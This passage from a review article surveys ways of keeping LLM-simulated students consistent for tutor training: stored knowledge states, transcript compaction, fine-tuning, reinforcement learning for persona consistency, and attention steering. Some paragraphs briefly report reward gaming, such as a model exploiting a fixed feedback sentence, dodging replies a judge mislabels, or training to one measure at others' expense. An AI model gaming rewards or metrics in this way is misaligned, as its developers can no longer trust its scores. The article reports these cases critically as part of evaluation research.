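The tutoring results better indicate how persistent the students' mistakes are. On primary-school word problems, the students initially got 4.3% correct. After up to five hints from a tutor, only 8.4% had solved the problem, compared with 66.4% after worked examples. By contrast, many of the models in Do and colleagues' study reached the right answer after a single "try again". The problems and models differed, and Ambati and colleagues didn't run their students without a stored state, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the state contributed.

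These simulated students may be too stubborn. In the Eedi trial, about two-thirds of real pupils corrected their answer after one written hint. AdaTutor's hints were much less detailed, with no more than 20 words and no mention of which operation to use, which explains part of the gap. The update rules could explain more of it, because they tell the model to judge only what the teacher has supplied. A student who works something out for herself after a nudge therefore cannot change her own state.

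This matters for a tutor trained on such students. After training, AdaTutor gave a worked example in 80.5% of its first messages on those word problems. The simulator's rules favour any tutor who spells out the method, though worked examples may well suit real pupils too. Ambati and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't demonstrate human learning.

### Limiting how much a student can absorb

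In AdaTutor, one good explanation can take Nina from a misconception to mastery. In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that makes this change more gradual. Its learners ask an AI assistant questions about mathematics or a professional field, so they resemble people studying on their own more than pupils in a lesson.

KnowSim represents a topic as a graph of roughly 10 to 30 concepts, with links from each concept to those that depend on it. The learner is unaware of a concept, struggles with it, partly understands it or knows it well. A novice starts out unaware of half the concepts and knows a tenth of them well. After each exchange, a language model labels how well the assistant explained each concept, and ordinary program code then computes the new state from these rules:

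- A good explanation moves the learner up one level. A passing mention only makes an unaware learner aware of the concept.
- The learner can't understand a concept better than its weakest prerequisite allows.
- Too much material at once slows all progress.
- Knowledge never declines during a session.

The third rule uses a load *L*, which counts unfamiliar concepts more heavily, and a capacity τ equal to about 55% of the number of concepts. When the load exceeds the capacity, every step upwards shrinks by the factor

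$$\eta_t = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{L_t - \tau}{\tau}\right)^2}$$

For a topic with 20 concepts, the capacity is 11. If an assistant's long answer mentions eight concepts the learner has never met, with a load of 1.75 each, and four she struggles with, with a load of 1 each, the total load is 18 and the factor is about 0.71. A well-explained concept then advances by 0.71 of a level, and this partial progress carries over to later exchanges.

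A rule like this could define "gradual" change, which TutorUp's prompt required but left undefined. But KnowSim doesn't model boredom or frustration, so a designer would have to write separate rules for how a reluctant pupil becomes more engaged.

Lee and colleagues tested whether simulated learners favour the same assistants as real people, using 705 sessions in which people had talked to different assistants. The simulated sessions ran for at most 15 exchanges. When people clearly did better with one assistant or rated it higher, KnowSim favoured the same one in 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics and 26 of 35 for professional questions. It matched people in all 13 comparisons for novices in mathematics, but did no better than chance for intermediate learners.

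Lee and colleagues also report results from simpler simulators for the quality of the interaction. KnowSim agreed with people 77% of the time, compared with 73% for a simulator with a profile and an initial knowledge state that never changed, and 68% for one with only a description of the learner's level. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether updating the state helps, but there were only 22 comparisons, and the simulator with an updated state agreed with people on 17 of them while the one with a fixed state agreed on 16. The test also measures only how simulators rank assistants. A simulator could rank them correctly even if its learners contradicted themselves, because errors that affect every assistant equally would cancel out.

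### When the record is wrong

A stored state introduces errors that a student without one can't make. Suppose the software had marked Nina's skill as mastered after the tutor's second message, which only told her what "twice" doesn't mean. She would have solved the problem at once and gone on solving similar ones, and a trainee would conclude that contradicting a pupil is enough to teach her. When there is no stored state, a sudden right answer conflicts with the persona, which might bring later replies back in line with it. A mistaken update removes that conflict because it changes the student's official description to match the error.

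Such mistakes seem to be uncommon in AdaTutor. The judge model rated 29 of 31 state changes as supported by the tutor's feedback. But it checked only the replies that followed a change, so this figure leaves out explanations that should have changed the state and didn't. In those cases, the student would seem to the tutor to be ignoring good teaching.

KnowSim's program code applies the rules perfectly, but the results depend on the labelling model being right. If that model wrongly credits the assistant with a good explanation of a concept, the rule against forgetting means the learner keeps the gain for the rest of the session. Every concept that depends on the explained one also becomes easier to learn.

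The categories in the record also limit what it can preserve. "Struggling" describes how weak a learner's grasp is, but not what she believes. KnowSim prompts the model to invent natural errors, such as a misremembered formula, so the learner could make one error now and a different one later without contradicting her recorded state. AdaTutor writes out the belief itself, which is more useful to a tutor trying to diagnose a misconception.

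A record makes some failures easier to trace than a transcript alone, which shows only the wrong behaviour. If Nina suddenly knows the answer, a developer can check whether the record changed too early or the reply ignored it. The first problem calls for a better update rule, and the second for a better way of writing replies.

### Starting from a student's past work

A designer can write the initial state by hand or base it on a real student. *Embracing Imperfection* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) based it on real students, using 40 past tasks from each of 100 students on an online programming platform.

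For every past task, a language model lists the concepts involved and marks each one "Bad" if the student made a mistake with it and "Good" if not. It then summarises the marks into an overall judgement of each concept and links the concepts in a graph. When a new task arrives, the software finds the five most relevant concepts and the past task that shares most of them. Matching tasks by wording would be misleading, because "calculate the factorial of a number" reads much like "calculate the double of a number" but requires different knowledge.

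In Wu and colleagues' method, the model predicts how the student will approach the task, including likely errors, and writes a solution that matches the prediction. It then revises the solution in up to three rounds, scoring two candidates per round against the prediction. They report a 100% improvement in simulation accuracy over the methods they compared it with.

The test consisted of ten further tasks per student, with no conversation. All the records came from a single week because the method assumes that the student's knowledge does not change. The method therefore provides a realistic starting point for a student state, but no rule for updating it and no evidence about drift.

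Its revision step could still be useful in dialogue. AdaTutor's software checks that a reply has the required format, but doesn't check the student's mathematics against the record. A system could instead generate two candidate replies and send the one that fits the state better. This might catch some of the departures found in AdaTutor's replies, but it would require extra calls to the model and make the tutor wait longer.

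### Events, and who said what

A record of skills doesn't prevent every kind of forgetting. Nina's state wouldn't show that she had drawn a picture of the marbles or mentioned a brother. AdaTutor leaves such events to the transcript, which is manageable over five tutor messages. For a longer lesson, the software could keep a second list of what the student has done and said about herself. The list would need its own update rule, because an invented detail added by mistake would also be treated as fact from then on.

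The transcript can also make the model lose track of which speaker it is playing. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) worked on this problem with two language models, one playing a client who seeks advice and the other responding. The software stores each message with its speaker's name. Before a model writes, the software labels every message in the history as that model's own or its partner's, without changing the words or their order. For a simulated student, it would label earlier student messages "self" and tutor messages "partner". With several students on one shared list, as in TutorUp, each student would need its own labelled version.

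Luo and Laban compared this method with a standard history in which both models received the same role labels. They looked for echoing, which they define as at least one message in which a speaker takes on the partner's role. Across nine pairings of three models, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard history and in none with the relabelled history. An automatic judge flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, but the annotators rejected every case.

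Relabelling had a smaller effect on persona drift. The researchers questioned the client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during conversations of up to 20 messages, or about ten client replies. They measured how far the later answers moved from the original ones, on a scale where 0 means no change in meaning. Relabelling significantly reduced this movement in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.042. These answers are a kind of self-report, which can stay steady while visible behaviour changes, as in the ADHD study. The echoing result is more convincing because people read the conversations themselves.

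For student simulation, relabelling should help most with role reversals, such as the advice-seeking student who began giving advice. It may help less with competence leakage. Xu and colleagues tried something similar, replaying a conversation as separate messages instead of pasting it into the system prompt. Lapses became less frequent in the science lesson but hardly changed in subtraction.

### Shortening the transcript

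If old messages make a model more likely to drift, removing them might help. Developers can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. They can also let the software do this automatically when the context fills up, which is called compaction.

The largest body of evidence on compaction comes from coding assistants, not simulated students. Ding and colleagues examined 169 compactions in 57 real work sessions and measured drift before and after each one. Average drift fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3. In one long session they studied more closely, drift increased after a compaction about as often as it decreased.

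The larger sample had little drift to remove, averaging 0.165 points, and the judge models disagreed about whether there was any. Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat changes smaller than 0.08 as negligible, which is about half of that average. The finding therefore rules out a dependable reset more clearly than a partial one. These models also drifted away from the manner of an assistant, whereas simulated students tend to drift towards it.

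They also found that shuffled sessions, and sessions from unrelated projects, shifted the models' manner about as much as the real history did. This suggests why a summary might not help: the general kind of text in the context seems to matter more than the exact sequence of events, and a summary of a coding session is still about coding. Summarising also had mixed effects in the experiments by Robinette and colleagues.

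A summary can also distort the simulated student's history. Suppose a tutor led Mia step by step through converting ½ and ⅓ to sixths, and the software condensed the episode to "Mia found that ½ + ⅓ = ⅚." The summary is true, but it leaves out the tutor's help, so the model may treat the method as something Mia can do alone. A summary could also omit her drawing of two pizzas.

A developer who has to shorten the transcript could keep the persona and the student state outside the summary, so that the summarising model can't alter them. None of these studies tested this arrangement on a simulated student. To test it fairly, a researcher could stop a lesson partway through, shorten the transcript with and without a protected state, and give both versions of the student the same problems and the same questions about earlier events.

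## Does training a model work better than prompting it?

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further, for example on messages that real pupils wrote, whereas reminders and stored records change only what the model reads.

Scarlatos and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on dialogues from Eedi, in which a trained tutor helps a middle-school pupil with a multiple-choice mathematics problem by online chat. They fine-tuned two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,147 dialogues. They also prompted two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, in several ways. Each simulator then wrote its own version of the student's messages in 382 other dialogues, and seven measures compared these with what the pupil really wrote:

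- **Dialogue act:** whether the message does the same kind of thing, such as answering or asking for information.
- **Correctness:** whether it is right when the pupil was right and wrong when the pupil was wrong.
- **Error:** whether it contains the same error, if the pupil made one.
- **Knowledge:** whether it changes an automatic estimate of the pupil's skills by a similar amount.
- **Meaning** and **wording:** how close the two texts are in content, and how far their words overlap.
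- **Tutor response:** how probable it makes the tutor's real next message.

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

| Measure | Plain prompt (GPT-4.1) | Reasoning (GPT-5 mini) | Prompt with summary (GPT-4.1) | Fine-tuned (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue act | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Correctness | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Error | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
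| Knowledge | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Wording | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Tutor response | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The model in the last column first learned to reproduce pupils' messages. In a second round of training, which added little, it learned to prefer whichever of two of its own replies had the higher average score on the seven measures.

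The fine-tuned model beat both prompts on the same five of the seven measures. The plain prompt did slightly better on correctness, mostly because the prompted model usually answered correctly and most of the pupils' answers were correct too. The prompt with a summary had an unfair advantage, since the summary described how the real pupil behaved in the same dialogue, including the part still to come.

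The summary helped with errors. Without it, no method reproduced the pupil's actual error more than about 8% of the time. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because nobody could predict every slip a child will make. But for a tutor practising diagnosis, accurate errors matter more than accurate style, and the fine-tuned model's lowest score was for errors. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring mathematics judged a sample of the replies, and they also found the fine-tuned model best on dialogue acts and language, and the prompt with a summary best on correctness and errors.

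All the methods did badly in the first few messages and better later on. The simulators were continuing a real pupil's transcript, so each new message gave them more of the child's own writing to work from, and their own lapses couldn't influence later replies. The study therefore can't show whether a simulator would drift out of character when talking to a tutor by itself.

The fine-tuned model also differed from real pupils in style. Its messages averaged 2.28 words, compared with 4.11 for real pupils and 10.89 for GPT-4.1 when its prompt included an example dialogue. It rarely made typing mistakes, and it wrote in much the same way whichever pupil it was playing. Some real pupils wrote a great deal and others sounded helpless throughout, but none of the methods adapted well to such differences, so a tutor might find one simulated student convincing but the next too similar.

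### Rewarding consistency across a conversation

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tested models in conversations where every reply, good or bad, stayed in the transcript. One model played a student talking to a teacher, a patient talking to a therapist, or a person making small talk, and a second model played the other speaker. The conversations ran for 10, 20, 40 or 60 messages, so the longest contained 30 student replies.

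The student's persona described a way of learning. One primary-school pupil, for example, learned best from short stories and was supposed to keep asking for them, however the teacher taught. The personas specified no misconceptions or gaps in knowledge, and the students were prompted to demonstrate what they knew, so the results provide no evidence about competence leakage.

Abdulhai and colleagues define three kinds of consistency. In the formulas, *P* is the persona, $r_t$ is the simulated person's reply number *t*, and *T* is the number of replies. *J* is a judge model's verdict, which is 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they conflict.

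**Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of replies that fit the persona:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

**Line-to-line consistency** is the share of replies that fit everything the person has said before. The minimum means that a conflict with any one earlier reply is enough to score 0:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

**Q&A consistency** uses multiple-choice questions that the judge has written about the persona. The model answers all *K* questions at each point in the conversation, and the score is the share of its answers $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ that match the right answers $a_k$:

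$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Line-to-line consistency can mislead a developer who uses it alone. If shy Mia were talkative from her first reply onward, her replies would agree with one another but contradict her persona. In longer conversations, two of the untrained models scored higher on line-to-line consistency but fitted their personas less well.

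The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first on example dialogues and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model wrote a reply, the judge compared it with the persona, and the verdict became the reward. Over many replies, the model shifted towards the kind that the judge accepted. These are the prompt-to-line scores:

| Role | Before training | After example dialogues | After reinforcement learning | Larger untrained models (Llama 70B, Qwen3 32B) |
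|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.64, 0.46 |
| Small talk | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97, 0.99 |

The paper reports that training reduced inconsistency by over 55%, and its scores imply even larger reductions. The share of simulated students' replies that conflicted with their persona fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, a drop of 97%. For simulated patients, the drop was 72%. Training achieved these improvements over prompts that already reminded the models to stay in their roles.

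For the student role, though, a larger model with no extra training did almost as well. Training also had little drift to prevent, since the untrained student scored 0.85 in the shortest conversations and 0.83 in the longest. The simulated patients are better evidence about drift, because their scores fell from 0.74 to 0.57 as conversations grew longer before training, and only from 0.95 to 0.88 after it. Larger models didn't solve the patients' problem. Simulated patients tend to recover after a few kind words from the therapist, much like the bored pupil who suddenly becomes keen.

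The same judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, and it made mistakes. In one published example, a simulated college student who liked to connect ideas across subjects scored 0.4. According to the judge's explanations, all five of her replies suited this persona, but the judge marked three of them "YES", which in this test means a contradiction. Some of the inconsistency measured before training may therefore have been the judge's error, and a model can earn rewards by avoiding replies that the judge tends to mislabel. However, the judge agreed with human raters on 90% of the student replies they checked, and Abdulhai and colleagues report that people also found the trained models more consistent.

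They acknowledge that their method treats a persona as fixed and may penalise justified changes. For example, the model would lose reward if the student it plays came to enjoy a different way of learning because the teacher used it well.

### Training a student to keep a misconception

Do and colleagues used training to try to raise the Selective Flip Score, their measure of how much more often a student reaches the right answer after relevant feedback than after irrelevant or empty feedback.

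The training had up to three parts:

1. **Examples.** GPT-4o-mini wrote three replies for each kind of feedback to a wrong answer. After relevant feedback, the student had to understand and correct the mistake. After irrelevant or empty feedback, she had to defend her answer, keep it or express confusion. A judge model discarded replies that broke these rules, and the student model learned from the rest.
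2. **Preferences.** The researchers collected bad replies from the newly trained model, mostly cases in which it had corrected itself without good reason. They paired each with a good reply and trained the model to prefer the good one.
3. **Rewards.** As an alternative to the second step, the model wrote new replies and received points according to whether it reached the right answer.

In the third part, reaching the right answer after relevant feedback earned 1 point and failing to do so cost 1 point. After irrelevant or empty feedback, reaching the right answer cost half a point and failing to reach it earned half a point. If *F* is the share of replies that reach the right answer, the average reward is 2*F* − 1 after relevant feedback and ½ − *F* after either of the other kinds. With the three kinds of feedback equally common, the overall average is

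$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2F_T - 1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - F_M\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - F_G\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left[F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)\right]$$

The subscripts stand for targeted (relevant), misaligned (irrelevant) and generic (empty) feedback. The constants cancel, and the expression in square brackets is the Selective Flip Score. A model with a higher average reward therefore has a higher score.

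The examples alone produced most of the improvement:

| Model | Gain on Malrule | Gain on Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +0.56 | +0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.45 | +0.09 |

Preference training after that changed little. Training with rewards helped more reliably. In three of the four combinations of model and problem set, it made the simulated students more responsive to relevant feedback but not to irrelevant feedback. The exception was Llama on the Eedi questions, where responsiveness to both kinds rose. Eedi divides misconceptions more finely, so a hint about a closely related misconception may be hard to tell from a relevant one.

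There is a shortcut that could explain part of these gains. The empty feedback was always the same sentence, so a model could learn never to change its answer after reading it. For Qwen on Malrule, this trick would have raised the score from 0.01 to about 0.48:

$$0.94 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.92 + 0) = 0.48$$

The trained model scored higher than the shortcut alone would explain, so it must also have learned to resist irrelevant hints. On the Eedi questions, however, the shortcut could account for the whole gain. Models trained on one set of problems also improved substantially on the other, which suggests that they had learned more than the details of particular problems. But the empty sentence was the same in both sets, so the shortcut may also explain some of that improvement.

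The example replies came from a language model following the researchers' rules, not from real pupils. Real pupils sometimes find their own mistake when a teacher asks them to try again, but this training teaches simulated students not to. The training also covers only one reply to one piece of feedback, so it is unknown whether a trained student would still hold its misconception after the tenth irrelevant hint.

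### A separate model for each student

*StudentSim* addresses the sameness that Scarlatos and colleagues found by training one simulator for each real learner. It covers 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 mathematics students. Few learners leave enough records to train a model from scratch, so the training has two stages. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model first trains on the pooled records of 100 or 200 other learners in the same subject to learn common mistakes. It then trains on one person's records, about 1,000 in chess, 153 in mathematics and 73 in English.

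The paper's first measure, fidelity, is how well a simulator reproduces what its learner did on new problems. In chess this means the same move, in mathematics the same choice from four options, and in English a similar rate and mix of errors. The second, guidance responsiveness, is how often the simulator switches to the corrected answer after a tutor's guidance. For comparison, GPT-5.4 received each learner's profile and past work in its prompt.

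| Subject | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Training more than doubled fidelity in chess, but this may be because GPT-5.4 is weak at predicting human moves. Maia2, a model built for that purpose, scored 0.45. In mathematics, training raised fidelity by less than three percentage points.

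The gains in responsiveness are harder to interpret. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so the real learners never saw it. The training records then ended with the best move or the right answer, regardless of how the learner would have responded. The simulator therefore learned to accept good advice, but it could not learn from these records when a particular person would ignore or misunderstand it. In the Eedi trial, about a third of real pupils still answered wrongly after reading a written hint.

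*StudentSim* also includes a rare test of whether a better simulated student helps train a better tutor. The researchers trained a chess tutor by rewarding guidance that led a simulated student to a stronger move. Eight competitive players then rated the guidance. They found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of responses from the tutor trained with StudentSim, compared with 71.6% from a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7% from a tutor without this training. They also rated the StudentSim tutor higher for teaching quality and for how well its guidance suited the student.

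However, that tutor's reward also penalised guidance that misdescribed the board and favoured the intended teaching style. Raters were asked about factual accuracy and fit with the student, which are close to what these two additions rewarded, so the simulated student may deserve only some of the credit. The experiment also used the pooled version of the simulated student, so it can't show whether a separate model for each learner helps to train a tutor.

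### Changing how the model pays attention

A developer can also change the calculations a model performs as it writes, without training it further. Li and colleagues tried this in 2024 with split-softmax, which directly increases the system prompt's share of the model's attention to counter attention decay.

If the system prompt's tokens together receive a share π of the attention, the method raises this share to π^*k*, where *k* is a number between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weight on each token:

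$$\alpha'_{i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{i} & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The new weights still add up to 1. If Mia's persona receives 10% of the attention and *k* is ½, its share rises to √0.1, or about 32%, and every other token's weight falls by about a quarter. A smaller *k* has a stronger effect, and *k* = 1 leaves the weights unchanged.

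The extra attention to the prompt leaves less for everything else in the context, including the tutor's latest question. Li and colleagues therefore compared methods at settings that lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by about the same amount. In conversations of 16 messages, split-softmax kept Llama 2 70B closer to its instructions in the early rounds, but repeating the system prompt worked better in the later ones. Unlike split-softmax, repetition takes up a good deal of the context. The comparison used only five system prompts.

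*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested a similar boost on a small Qwen model that had to answer in French while a user wrote in English for eight turns. The model kept to French throughout in 78% of conversations without the boost and in 84% to 91% with it. With 32 conversations in each condition, chance could explain the difference. When the model had to write a single reply of fixed length, the boost also raised the share of replies whose second half discussed the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although much of this was filler after a story had ended. A simulated student with the same fault might tell the tutor how shy she is instead of acting shy.

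Instruction-guided attention, which produced Robinette and colleagues' 79% improvement, is a similar method. A persona defines behaviour less precisely than their checkable instructions do, and increasing the model's attention to "Mia is shy" doesn't determine what a shy child would say next.

Other methods adjust the model's internal state instead of its attention. *DIAL* (2026) pushes that state towards a chosen concept at every token. Over ten turns, this preserved the concept better than an instruction in the first message did. But even with continuous correction, the effect was weaker than when the model answered the same requests separately.

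### What training costs

A teacher can rewrite a persona in a few minutes and try it immediately. To train a model for each role, Abdulhai and colleagues needed two or three days to generate and score the training conversations, then about ten hours of reinforcement learning on at least three high-end processors. They tested the result on ten personas from their existing collection, so it is unclear how well a trained model would play a new persona.

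Learning from example replies takes much less time, about half an hour in the same study, but real tutoring transcripts are scarce outside a few subjects and platforms. A language model can generate plenty of examples, but a second model trained on them learns to imitate the first model's portrayal of students.

Changing a model's attention or internal state requires access to its inner workings, which companies generally don't give to users of their commercial models. All the simulated students in these training experiments ran on open models with no more than 8 billion parameters. They beat far more capable commercial systems on several measures, so small size doesn't much limit how well a model can sound like a pupil. Size could matter more when a tutor asks something unexpected, but a test based on recorded problems won't show whether it does.

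Training can also raise a model's score on a measure without improving the model in the way its designers intended. Scarlatos and colleagues trained their smaller model on one measure at a time. The version rewarded only for matching pupils' correctness scored best on that measure, but lowest of any version on dialogue acts, knowledge, meaning and tutor response. Rewarding the average of the measures avoided the worst of this, but averaging can't protect against errors that a judge model makes consistently. Scarlatos and colleagues therefore recommend that experts evaluate the replies directly whenever a measure was also used as a reward.
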